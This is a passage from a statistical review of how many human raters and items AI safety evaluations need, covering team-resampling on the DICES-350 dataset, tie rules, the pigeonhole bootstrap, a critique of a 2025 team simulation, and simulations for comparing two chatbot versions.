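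The study also fits a curve to the lowest kappa found at each group size. For ten people out of 45, the curve gives 28% of the full group's kappa. This estimate depends partly on the number of random orders, since trying more orders tends to find groups with lower kappa.

Average agreement stays flat as raters are added, however many a reliable label needs. Herrmann and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 people in which agreement did not improve beyond two raters. They describe this as suggesting that two are enough, but it is little evidence either way.

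### Drawing the same rater twice

The standard bootstrap draws with replacement, so it can pick the same rater more than once for a team. DICES-350 has 21 Asian raters. If a quota team needs four of them, the chance that at least one person appears twice is 1 − (20/21 × 19/21 × 18/21), or 26%. For teams drawn from all 104 raters, the chance is 3% with three members and 36% with ten.

In a team of three, a rater who appears twice has two of the three votes and decides every label. Duplicates therefore make the majority vote less reliable, but they raise pairwise agreement because the two copies of a rater always agree. In the made-up table, drawing with replacement lowers the average match rate for teams of three from 82% to 78% and raises pairwise agreement from 56% to 62%.

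Drawing without replacement is the more natural way to estimate an average, because a real team has distinct members. Drawing with replacement is still defensible, because the second copy of a rater can represent a similar person outside the pool, and the match rate on any single item then follows the binomial formula exactly.

Drawing raters without replacement is less suitable for estimating how much teams of new people would vary. For an average of ratings from four of the 21 Asian raters, it makes the standard deviation about 10% too small, compared with only 2% when drawing with replacement. Hesterberg warns that the error from drawing with replacement can become severe when researchers draw separately from very small groups. In a British survey of welfare cheating with two people in each group, the bootstrap standard error would have been 29% too small.

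### Teams that are part of their own reference

When three people vote "safe" or "unsafe", either all three match the majority or two of them do. On average, then, raters match their own team's majority at least two thirds of the time, even if they never look at the item. For three raters, the exact relationship is

average match with own majority = (1 + average pairwise agreement) / 2

If three people flip coins, any two of them agree half the time, so each matches the group's majority 75% of the time. This falls to 64% for nine people and 54% for 101. Each person would match a reference they had no vote in 50% of the time, whatever the size of the group.

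Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a test looks more accurate than it is when its result forms part of the standard used to judge it. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared annotators with majority labels that included their own votes. Even with that advantage, 27 of the 82 people who labeled texts for disgust had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. Their agreement would presumably have been lower if the majority labels had excluded their own votes.

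*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) measures consensus by the share of annotators who match their panel's median or most common score. It sets different thresholds for panels of three and nine, partly because nine people are almost never unanimous.

The same inflation occurs when teams are compared with the pool they come from. If all 104 raters in a pool flipped coins, a team of three would match the pool majority about 56% of the time and a team of nine about 60%. An evaluator could mistake the difference for a benefit of larger teams. The effect is strongest on items that split the pool almost evenly and almost disappears when the pool has a clear majority.

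The usual remedy is to leave the person or team out of the reference. *ConfTriage* (2026), a study of AI assessments of lung nodules, compares each radiologist with the median of the others. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) removes one of four human raters at a time and tests whether that rater or a language model is closer to the other three. The comparison is fair because neither the removed rater nor the model contributes to the reference.

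For a simulated team, the reference can be the rest of the pool or a second team with no members in common. Excluding the team's members from the reference can make the result too low when the vote is close and the pool is small. In conversation 2 above, removing any "unsafe" voter leaves a 3–3 tie, and removing any "safe" voter leaves a 4–2 majority for "unsafe", so no single rater clearly matches the other six. This error averages out over many pools because a rater who is left out is independent of the rest.

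Another reason agreement is higher with a majority vote than with one person's label is that the majority vote contains less random error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agreed more with the majority of three human coders than with individual coders, even though the models did not vote.

### Ties and "unsure" votes

When an item has no majority, researchers often discard it or ask another annotator, according to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023). The way a simulation handles ties also affects its results. On an item that splits the pool 60/40, a team of four ties 35% of the time. If a coin flip settles the ties, the team matches the pool majority 65% of the time. If the simulation drops tied votes, the match rate rises to 73%, but only because it excludes many of the hardest cases.

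Asking a fifth rater whenever four people tie raises the match rate to 68%, the same as for a team of five. A fifth vote can't overturn a 3–1 or 4–0 result, so the evaluator needs it only for ties. On this item, the evaluator would pay for an average of 4.35 votes instead of five.

Some tie rules favor one label without anyone intending it. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for combining labels from language models, settles ties by alphabetical order. If the first label wins, every tie between "safe" and "unsafe" becomes "safe".

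Even rare ties can change a study's findings. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares AI models with people who answered questions about images under four viewing conditions. About 6% of the group votes were ties. When the researchers counted ties as correct, eight models of one type best matched people in a particular condition. The number fell to five when they dropped the ties. It returned to eight when they counted ties as incorrect, but one of the models was different.

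"Unsure" votes also need a counting rule. Suppose 50 raters call a reply safe, 47 call it unsafe and seven are unsure. If "unsure" is a separate label, the most common answer is "safe", but if it counts as unsafe, the majority is "unsafe" by 54 to 50.

Another option is to ignore "unsure" votes, which makes the team smaller. If the 6% of "unsure" ratings in DICES-350 were spread evenly, 17% of teams of three would have at least one, and most of those teams would be left with two votes and could tie. Leaving out ambiguous items avoids this problem but makes the set easier. *ConfTriage* leaves out items when the radiologists' consensus falls in the middle of the scale.

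### One team for all items or new raters for each

The procedure above keeps each team together for the whole set, but a simulation can also draw new raters for each item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions.

- The computer draws items and raters separately, and each rater keeps their own ratings on all the drawn items.
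- The computer draws items, then picks new raters for each one from the people who rated it.
- The computer draws batches of items that the same people rated, then draws items and raters within each batch.

The first version needs a complete table such as DICES-350. The third suits crowdsourced data such as the Stanford toxicity dataset, in which the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) ignores raters' identities and treats the ratings on each item as an anonymous sample.

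If the set of items is fixed, drawing new raters for each one changes the spread of the results but not the expected match rate. In the made-up table, it lowers the standard deviation between teams of three from 19 points to 15. Raters C and F disagree with the pool majority on both close conversations, so a team of three that includes them fails to match it on either one. Drawing new raters for each item makes it less likely that the same pair decides both votes. For the same reason, simulations that don't keep each rater's ratings together can make differences between AI models look more certain than they are.

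Hesterberg generally advises drawing bootstrap samples the same way the real sample was drawn. If one small team will rate everything, the simulation should draw raters and keep all of each rater's ratings together. If a crowdsourcing platform gives each item to whoever is available, drawing new raters for each item matches the real process more closely, although some people will still rate many items.

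### What more replicates cannot fix

The three replicates above gave a mean match rate of 73%, while the mean for all 35 teams was 82%. This gap is simulation noise. The typical size of the noise is the standard deviation between replicates divided by the square root of the number of replicates. With a standard deviation of 19 points, the noise is typically 11 points for three replicates, 0.8 points for 500 and 0.2 points for 10,000. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 replicates for routine use, so that two people who analyze the same data get nearly the same answer.

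Every replicate draws on the same seven raters and five conversations, so running more replicates gives no information about people outside the pool. If rater B had called conversation 2 safe, the pool majority for that conversation would have been "safe" instead of "unsafe". A different pool might well contain more people who would call it safe.

The choice of items also adds uncertainty. In the mixed set from the previous section, two thirds of the items split the pool 90/10 and the rest split it 55/45. If a researcher draws 350 items at random from a large collection with that mix, the share of close items varies by chance, which gives the average match rate for teams of three a standard error of about one percentage point. With 30 items, the standard error is 3.4 points.

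The spread between replicates measures how much results differ from team to team. An evaluator who reports an average match rate also needs to know how much that average would change with different raters and items, which the spread doesn't measure.

### The pigeonhole bootstrap

To estimate this uncertainty, researchers can redraw both the raters and the items. Owen (2007) studies a simple way to do this in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*. For DICES-350, researchers would draw 350 conversations with replacement and, separately, 104 raters with replacement. The new table would contain each drawn rater's label for each drawn conversation. If a conversation is drawn three times and a rater twice, that rater's label for the conversation appears six times, as in an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018). Researchers recalculate the result for each new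 table, and the spread of those results indicates how uncertain the original result is.

A simpler method would redraw the 36,400 individual ratings as if they were independent. But ratings by the same strict person tend to be similar, as do ratings of the same offensive reply. For the average of a complete table of this size, the true variance is

variance of the average = V(items)/350 + V(raters)/104 + V(rest)/36,400

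Here V(items) is the variation between conversations, V(raters) is the variation in raters' overall strictness, and V(rest) is all remaining variation. Redrawing individual ratings divides all three by 36,400.

Suppose that differences between conversations account for a fifth of the variation in the DICES-350 labels, differences in raters' strictness for a tenth, and other causes for the rest. The true standard error of the 33% share of "unsafe" ratings is then about 1.85 percentage points. Redrawing individual ratings would give an estimate of only 0.25 points, while the pigeonhole bootstrap comes within 2% of the true standard error.

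The gap can be much larger in other datasets. For 100 million film ratings from Netflix, Owen shows that redrawing individual ratings understates the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,200. The pigeonhole bootstrap instead overstates the variance, but with two factors, such as raters and items, its estimate is at most about three times the true value. Owen and Eckles (2012) report this bound in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* and extend the approach to tables with more factors. The statistician Peter McCullagh had proved in 2000 that no bootstrap from a very broad class can be exact for this kind of data.

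An evaluator can combine the pigeonhole bootstrap with the team simulation by redrawing the whole table many times and simulating teams within each new table. Each redrawn table contains, on average, about 66 of the 104 raters, many of them more than once. A simulated team can then include the same rater more than once, which distorts the average match rate. The evaluator should therefore calculate the average from the original table and use the redrawn tables only to estimate its uncertainty.

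The method also has less theoretical support for majority votes than for averages. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method becomes accurate in large tables for averages and other statistics that change smoothly with the data. A majority label doesn't change smoothly, because one person's vote can flip it. Averaging over many items and teams smooths out most of these flips, but on close items the pool majority can still change from one redrawn table to the next. Collecting ratings from a second panel is a more direct test.

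## The 2025 simulation of safety teams of three to ten raters

Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment*, used DICES-350 to simulate teams of three to ten raters. Mean reliability rose from 62% for teams of three to 70% for teams of ten, and they advised evaluators to use at least eight to ten raters from a mix of demographic groups. Their short conference paper doesn't define reliability exactly, so it is unclear what these percentages measure. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from larger teams and how much from more diverse ones.

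Before simulating teams, they estimated how strict different groups of raters are.

### A model of strict and lenient raters

Niu and colleagues call their method multi-facet Rasch modeling. Rasch models are common in educational testing, where the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a student's ability and a question's difficulty. The many-facet version also allows for the strictness of whoever marks the answer. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, a tutorial from December 2025, write it as

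ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − F

Here Pₖ is the chance that a rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance of the next lower score. B is the quality of the performance, D is the difficulty of the criterion, C is the rater's severity, and F is the extra difficulty of reaching score k. A severe rater gives low scores. This is confusing in safety work when high scores mean more harm, because the most "severe" rater then reports the least harm.

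The October study used a simpler model with two outcomes, unsafe and not unsafe:

log-odds of "unsafe" = baseline + race + topic + gender + race × topic + gender × topic + rater + conversation

The last two terms allow strictness to vary by rater and the tendency to be rated "unsafe" to vary by conversation. The race × topic terms allow the gap between racial groups to vary by topic. To have enough people in each group, Niu and colleagues combined the Black, Latine and multiracial raters into a group called "Other".

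| Group | Raters | "Unsafe" ratings | Coefficient relative to Asian raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 21 | 39.1% | – |
| Other | 58 | 33.9% | −0.73 (standard error 0.38, p = 0.059) |
| White | 25 | 28.7% | −1.05 (standard error 0.47, p = 0.025) |

Asian raters chose "unsafe" 36% more often than White raters. Age and gender had no clear effect.

A coefficient of −1.05 means that a White rater's odds of choosing "unsafe" are 0.35 times those of an Asian rater. The raw percentages give a ratio of 0.63. One reason for the difference is that the coefficient applies only to gender and sexual content, which is the model's comparison topic. For any other topic, the reader has to add the matching race × topic coefficient. Niu and colleagues highlight three of these coefficients.

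| Group and topic | Race × topic coefficient | Resulting gap from Asian raters |
|---|---|---|
| Other, miscellaneous | +0.57 (p = 0.013) | −0.16 |
| Other, political | +0.47 (p = 0.062) | −0.26 |
| White, health | +0.68 (p = 0.076) | −0.37 |

They read the last row as a trend toward higher detection by White raters in health conversations. But the resulting gap is still negative, so White raters remain less likely than Asian raters to call these conversations unsafe, though the gap is smaller than for gender and sexual content. The model also has 12 race × topic coefficients. If none reflected a real difference and the tests were independent, at least one would still reach p = 0.013 about 15% of the time.

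Legal conversations were the most likely to be rated "unsafe" (+1.91 relative to gender and sexual content), followed by conversations about violence (+1.52) and health (+0.90). The estimates for legal topics and violence are based on only about ten and about four of the 350 conversations (3% and 1%), respectively.

### How many ratings went into the model

Niu and colleagues describe the model's fit as excellent, with an AIC of 9,716.9 and a BIC of 9,933.2. These scores are for comparing models of the same data, where lower is better, so they can't show on their own that a model fits well. Their December tutorial recommends checks that can show this, such as counting how many ratings fall more than two standard deviations from the model's prediction.

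The AIC and BIC scores imply that the model was fitted to about 10,000 ratings, but the study's abstract gives the number as 36,400. BIC exceeds AIC by k × (ln n − 2), where k is the number of quantities the model estimates and n is the number of ratings. The published formula has 28 coefficients and two variances, so k is 30. The two scores differ by 216.3, which makes n about 10,000.

The AIC also suggests that the model was fitted to fewer than 36,400 ratings. To score that low on all 36,400, the model would have to assign the raters' actual answers a typical probability of about 88%, which is implausible when two raters agree only about 60% of the time. With 10,000 ratings, the typical probability would be 62%, which is more plausible. Niu and colleagues may have fitted the model to a random sample, but they don't mention one.

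### What the racial differences mean

Niu and colleagues call the share of "unsafe" ratings a detection rate, but a group with a higher rate is not necessarily more accurate. Oesterling and colleagues found raters who judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply, and those raters would have a high detection rate. But the experts were also stricter than the crowd. Aroyo and colleagues report that 30% of conversations had an "unsafe" gold label and a "safe" crowd majority, and only 4% had the reverse. A strict group might therefore match the experts more often, but Niu and colleagues did not compare the groups' ratings with the gold labels.

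They conclude that a rater's race significantly influences how safe a conversation seems. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis with more raters, found no clear effect of race alone but a strong one in combination with gender. It modeled the ratings of 252 people on 1,340 conversations, including the 350 here. It estimated, for example, that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, whereas the October result for Asian raters as a whole was in the opposite direction. The model in the October study has no race × gender term, so it cannot detect such combined effects.

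Ratings also differ by gender within the White group. *GRASP* reports that, among the same 104 raters, White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. If that puts their share of "unsafe" ratings at about 24%, the share for White women must be about 31%, close to the pool's 33%. The pool has only nine White men, so they may account for much of the difference between White raters and everyone else.

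The "Other" group can also hide differences. Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters. About 21% of simulated teams with three "Other" raters would have no Black member.

Individuals also differ a lot within each group. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) correlated each person's ratings of conversations with GPT-4's ratings of the same conversations. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107 across all raters and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups defined by race and gender, so knowing a rater's group did little to predict how closely that person would agree with the model.

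### The team simulation

In the second part of the study, Niu and colleagues chose 12 team compositions, each with a fixed number of Asian, White and Other raters. They simulated each one on four topics, with 500 bootstrap replicates. In each replicate, they drew a team, calculated its "pairwise reliability" and combined its ratings by majority vote.

| Team size | Mean reliability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 62.2% |
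| 6 | 65.8% |
| 8 | 69.0% |
| 9 | 69.5% |
| 10 | 70.3% |

Only two team compositions averaged 70% or more across the four topics. A team of ten with four Asian, three Other and three White raters averaged 70.3%, and a team of eight with three Asian, three Other and two White raters averaged 70.1%. Individual results ranged from 60.4% to 71.3%.

The mean for all teams of ten is the same as the result for the best make-up, so that make-up was probably the only one with ten members. If so, the figure for ten raters does not show how other teams of ten would perform. At least one other make-up must have had eight members, because the mean for that size is lower than 70.1%. If there was exactly one other, its reliability was about 67.9%.

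The differences between topics were small. Mean reliability was 67.0% for racial content, 66.6% for political content, 66.0% for miscellaneous content and 65.2% for health. About 28 of the conversations (8%) are about health and about 88 (25%) involve racial content. If reliability varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the gap between these two topics has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 1.8-point gap could easily be due to which conversations were chosen. Niu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the simulation.

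### What "reliability" could mean here

The description of the procedure includes both pairwise reliability and majority votes, so the percentages could measure any of several things, each of which would change differently with team size.

Average pairwise agreement is the most literal reading, but it makes the steady rise of eight points across team sizes hard to explain. Average pairwise agreement does not rise as random teams grow, though a particular mix of groups could raise or lower it slightly. The reading does fit the result for teams of three. In *GRASP*, Krippendorff's alpha is between 0.16 and 0.19 for the age and gender groups in this pool. With two labels and a third of ratings "unsafe", that corresponds to agreement on about 63% of conversations, close to the 62.2% for teams of three.

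The reported numbers do not fit another possible meaning of reliability, which is how often members match their own team's majority. At 63% pairwise agreement, that rate would start at about 82% for teams of three and fall in larger teams, but the reported numbers start much lower and rise.

A third possibility is the reliability of the team's average rating, which follows the Spearman–Brown formula. The table compares this with a fourth possibility, the chance that a team's majority vote matches the pool majority. The third column starts from the reported figure for three raters. The last column assumes that every conversation splits the pool 58/42 and that a coin flip settles ties.

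| Team size | Reported | Spearman–Brown, fitted at three raters | Match with pool majority, 58/42 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 61.9% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 76.7% | 64.7% |
| 8 | 69.0% | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| 9 | 69.5% | 83.2% | 69.0% |
| 10 | 70.3% | 84.6% | 69.0% |

The Spearman–Brown figures rise far faster than the reported results. The 58/42 column stays within two points of those results, so the reported rise is about what one would expect from majority votes on closely divided conversations. This only checks consistency and does not reconstruct what Niu and colleagues calculated. The 58/42 split was chosen to fit, and a single number can match the results even if the real procedure differed from the assumed one in many ways.

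The actual ratings also differ from this. In *GRASP*, an average of 69% to 71% of raters in each gender and age group chose the most popular label. A single rater drawn from the whole pool should therefore match the pool majority on about 69% of conversations. With two labels, a random team of three does at least as well as a single rater, so 62.2% is too low to be simply the rate at which teams match the pool majority.

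A rough model of the data shows how far apart the numbers are. It assumes that the share of raters who call a reply unsafe varies between conversations according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With an average of 33% and a spread that gives an alpha of 0.17, the expected results are as follows.

| Measure | Teams of 3 | Teams of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Match with pool majority | 79% | 86% |
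| Agreement between two separate teams | 71% | 80% |
| Reported by Niu and colleagues | 62.2% | 69.5% |

Both measures rise by about as much as the reported figures but start much higher. Counting "unsure" as a separate label or treating ties as failures would lower both measures, but probably by less than 17 points.

Missing votes might explain the rest. Niu and colleagues calculated pairwise reliability for "multiply rated conversations", although every conversation in the complete table was rated more than once. If the simulation used the sample of about 10,000 ratings implied by the AIC and BIC, a team of ten would have had fewer than three votes on a typical conversation, and a team of three would usually have had one or none. The reported team sizes would then greatly overstate how many people were voting. Confirming this guess would require the study's code.

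### Do teams of eight to ten exceed 70%?

The abstract states that diverse teams of eight to ten achieve more than 70% reliability, compared with 62% for smaller homogeneous teams. However, the means for eight and nine raters are 69.0% and 69.5%, and only the team of ten and one composition of the team of eight exceed 70%. The 62% is the mean for teams of three, and Niu and colleagues do not give a separate result for homogeneous teams of that size. The abstract in the conference paper calls the resulting guidelines preliminary, but the version in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research papers, omits that word.

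The differences around the threshold are also very small. A team of eight passed at 70.1%, while teams of nine missed by half a point on average. With two labels and coin flips for ties, the tenth member of a random team should add nothing. The reported gain of 0.8 points from nine to ten must come from something else, such as the demographic mix, the tie rule, "unsure" votes or noise. These results give an evaluator little help in choosing between eight, nine and ten raters.

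### Separating diversity from size

Niu and colleagues also report that more diverse teams were more reliable, with a correlation of 0.579. They measure diversity by Shannon entropy, which is

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the team in group i. A team from a single group scores 0, and a team with equal numbers from all three groups scores ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum.

| Team (Asian, Other, White) | Size | Entropy |
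|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 8 | 1.08 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 10 | 1.09 |

A team of three can therefore be as diverse by this measure as any larger team, and slightly more diverse than the two make-ups that reached 70%. If diversity were the main cause of high reliability, a balanced team of three should have done about as well as those two. The published results do not show how such a team performed, but they show that no make-up with fewer than eight raters reached 70%.

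Larger teams in the study tended to be more diverse, so diversity could correlate with reliability even if only size mattered. The five mean reliabilities in the table by team size correlate with size at 0.99. That figure is not directly comparable with 0.579, because averaging over make-ups removes much of the variation, but size clearly needs to be held constant before higher reliability is attributed to diversity. The study comes closest to doing this at size eight, where one make-up scored about a point above the average.

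The correlation is also less certain than Niu and colleagues report. With 12 make-ups, a correlation of 0.579 has a p-value just under 0.05. They give p < 0.01, which would require at least 19 independent data points. The study has 48 data points if each make-up is counted once per topic, but these are not independent, because the four results for each make-up share the same entropy score and all 48 come from the same 104 raters.

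Entropy is also highest when a team has equal numbers from each group, rather than when it resembles the pool. A team with the pool's proportions (20% Asian, 56% Other and 24% White) would score 0.99. Quotas can still help by preventing a team from being made up mostly of unusually strict or lenient people, but a correlation across teams of different sizes does not measure that benefit.

### Is 70% a good result, or a limit?

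Niu and colleagues treat 70% as a critical threshold without explaining why. In their December tutorial, they mention two similar conventions: a minimum of 0.70 for Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to a test's questions are with one another, and exact agreement of 60% to 70% between raters in performance assessments. A coefficient of 0.70 and an agreement rate of 70% are very different standards, because the coefficient is zero when there is no consistency.

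When a third of labels are "unsafe", chance alone produces about 56% raw agreement. Raw agreement of 70% then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.32, and 62.2% to about 0.14. If reliability means raw agreement, a team that just meets the 70% threshold is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

If reliability instead means matching the pool majority, 70% looks even weaker. Suppose half of the 350 gold labels are "unsafe". Given the mismatches that Aroyo and colleagues counted, the pool majority would then be "unsafe" on 50 − 30 + 4 = 24% of conversations. A team that always answered "safe" would match the pool majority on the other 76%, which is higher than every result in the simulation.

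Niu and colleagues also describe 70% as a practical upper bound for AI safety evaluation, because only two of their 12 make-ups reached it. But their largest team had ten members, and reliability was still rising at that size. Even if every conversation split the pool 58/42, a team of 25 would match the pool majority 79% of the time, and a team of 101 would do so 95% of the time.

Larger groups of raters give more repeatable results on these conversations, even though individual raters disagree. Movva and colleagues randomly split the 112 raters in one version of the data into two halves. For each conversation, they calculated the share of each half that chose "unsafe". The two sets of shares had a correlation of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 0.96). The average of three random raters had a correlation of 0.72 with the average of the whole pool. These are correlations between shares,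 and majority labels would be less repeatable.

### What a re-analysis could settle

In the simulation, larger teams were more reliable than smaller ones on all four topics, by whatever measure Niu and colleagues used, and teams of three did worst. This fits the theory of majority votes. The study does not establish that eight to ten raters are enough, that diversity caused the improvement, or that adding raters beyond ten would not improve reliability.

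Niu and colleagues used DICES-350 again in their December tutorial, this time to compare statistical methods. In a sample of five raters and 100 conversations, pairs of raters gave exactly the same answers between 28% and 63% of the time. The average intraclass correlation was 0.24, ranging from 0.03 for policy violations to 0.62 for political affiliation. They also found that "unsure" was never the most likely answer at any level of harm, and suggested defining it better or removing it. The tutorial does not return to the simulation of teams, and the ACL Anthology page for Biao Ma, who co-wrote the October study, lists no revised version of that study.

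The ratings are public, so other researchers can run the simulation again with every step specified. A useful version would look like this.

1. Use all 36,400 ratings and state how "unsure" and ties count. Running the simulation under several rules would show how much they matter.
2. Draw random teams of every odd size from 3 to 51. Compare each team's majority vote with that of a second team with no members in common, and separately with the majority of the remaining raters.
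3. Report chance-corrected agreement alongside the raw percentages, as well as the score of a team that always answers "safe".
4. Hold size constant and vary the make-up. For teams of nine, for example, compare three members from each of the three groups with nine random raters and with nine raters from a single group.
5. Redraw both the conversations and the raters to put a confidence interval on every difference.

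If teams of 25 or 51 clearly outperform teams of ten, 70% is not an upper bound. If balanced teams of nine do no better than random ones, the correlation with diversity came from team size. Finding out what the 62% and 70% figures measured would still require the original code.

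## Simulations of how many ratings a model comparison needs

A developer who has changed a chatbot usually wants to know whether the new version is safer than the old one. Mistakes on single items partly cancel out over a whole test set, so the comparison can be sound even if its majority votes are no more repeatable than those in the October 2025 simulation (62% to 70%). The evaluator still has to choose the number of items (N) and the number of ratings per item (K) within a fixed total of N × K ratings. For example, 1,000 ratings could cover 1,000 conversations rated once or 20 conversations rated 50 times.

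### How the simulator works

A method of comparing models is hard to test on real models, because nobody knows for certain which one is better. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* by simulating two models, one of them worse by design.

1. Gold ratings, G. For each item, the program draws an average rating and a spread, then K ratings around that average on a scale from 0 to 1. They represent a large pool of human raters.
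2. Model A. The program draws K responses per item from the same distribution as G, which makes A an ideal imitation of the raters.
3. Model B. The program shifts each item's average up or down by a random amount of at most ε, the perturbation, and draws K responses around the new average.
4. Score. A metric measures how far each model's responses are from G. The result is the difference between the two scores.
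5. Null distribution. The program pools A's and B's responses to each item and redraws both models from the mixture, so any remaining difference between them is luck.
6. p-value. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of null differences at least as large as the difference between A and B, averaged over the simulated test sets.

Since A really is better, the p-value should approach zero as N, K or ε grows. Researchers look for the smallest budget that brings it below 0.05. That budget doesn't guarantee a significant result in a single real test. If the differences follow a normal distribution with the same spread under both hypotheses, an average p-value of 0.05 means about three tests in four would be significant.

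Wein and colleagues used the simulator to check whether one test set of 1,000 items with five ratings each gives a good estimate of the true p-value. At a perturbation of 0.05, resampling the items but using only one fixed rating for each gave an estimate that was off by 0.063 even with the best metric, which is more than the significance threshold. Using all five ratings reduced the error to 0.002. The code is public as the *Variance Estimation Toolkit (VET)*, intended mainly to help plan human ratings for comparing two versions of an AI system.

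### When five to ten ratings are too few

In their 2026 paper on ratings per item, Homan and colleagues fitted the simulator to seven real datasets, most of them about offensive or hateful language. They then varied N and K far beyond the values in the datasets. Their main metric was mean absolute error, the distance between a model's average response and the average gold rating for each item, averaged over all items. The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance with this metric for each of five datasets.

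| Dataset | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Offensive tweets | 100,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 40,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Brexit hate speech | none | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 20,000 | 4,000 | 200 |

Halving the perturbation typically multiplied the required rating budget by four or more. At a perturbation of 0.1, 100 ratings per item (K = 100) gave the lowest p-value in six of the seven datasets. In the seventh, Measuring Hate Speech, five to ten ratings per item gave the lowest. Homan and colleagues conclude that five to ten ratings per item are not enough for many common metrics. Even with 1,000 items, comparisons using mean absolute error required at least 25 ratings per item.

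They also tested a metric called Wins, the share of items on which A is closer to the gold average than B. If A's error on an item is 0.10 in one simulation and 0.11 in the next, while B's stays at 0.12, A wins both times. More ratings per item would make the errors more precise without changing the winner, so Wins tends to gain more from extra items. Mean absolute error gains more from extra ratings per item because it changes with every small shift in an item's average.

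Very large values of K leave few items. For the toxicity data at a perturbation of 0.1, 2,000 ratings at K = 100 cover only 20 comments. Twenty are enough in the simulator because B's averages are a little off on nearly every comment. But a real chatbot may behave well on nearly all topics and fail badly on a few. If B is worse on only 1% of conversations, a test set of 20 would contain none of them 82% of the time.

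### Majority votes and the full spread of opinion

Safety labels are usually categories, such as safe, unsafe and unsure, rather than points on a scale. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, adapted the simulator to categories. Each item has a probability for each label, drawn from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. G and model A use those probabilities, and model B uses a mixture:

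B's probabilities = (1 − ε) × the item's probabilities + ε × random probabilities

If raters split 80/20 on an item and the random probabilities are 30/70, a perturbation of 0.3 gives B a split of 65/35.

The simulations covered budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and values of K from 1 to 500. Accuracy and total variation are the metrics that matter most here. For accuracy, the program takes the most common label among the K responses from each of G, A and B, then counts how often each model's label matches the gold label. Total variation compares the shares of each label, so if the raters are split 90/10 on an item, a model split 55/45 scores worse than one split 90/10. The table shows the smallest budget that reached significance at a perturbation of 0.3, with the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

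| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity | 2 | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) |
| DICES-350 | 3 | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2 | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 5 | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 12 | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) advise evaluators to add items to test whether a model matches the majority vote, and to add raters to capture the range of opinion. They write that reliable results often take more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough with the right balance of items and raters. The advice about ten raters suits total variation, but for accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best in four of the five datasets.

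*Forest vs Tree* explains why extra votes can hurt accuracy. As K grows, each model's most common response settles on its most likely one. B's most likely response is usually still the right one, so B catches up with A. Meanwhile the test set shrinks, which makes both scores noisier. Total variation avoids the first problem because it still reflects that B's responses are more evenly split than the raters'. The next table gives the share of runs in which A scored better, in simulations based on the toxicity data, each with 2,500 ratings.

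| K | Items | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

Many of the remaining runs must be ties when K is high, since two models often get the same accuracy on ten items. In this example, at least, total variation works nearly as well with one rating on each of 2,500 items as with 250 ratings on each of ten.

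Adding raters per item improves accuracy more when there are more labels, because one person's answer is then less likely to be the most common one. In simulations where some labels were more common than others, the best number of raters per item (K) was 1 with two labels, 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. Counting "unsure" as its own label adds to the number of labels, which is a reason to decide how to count it before choosing K.

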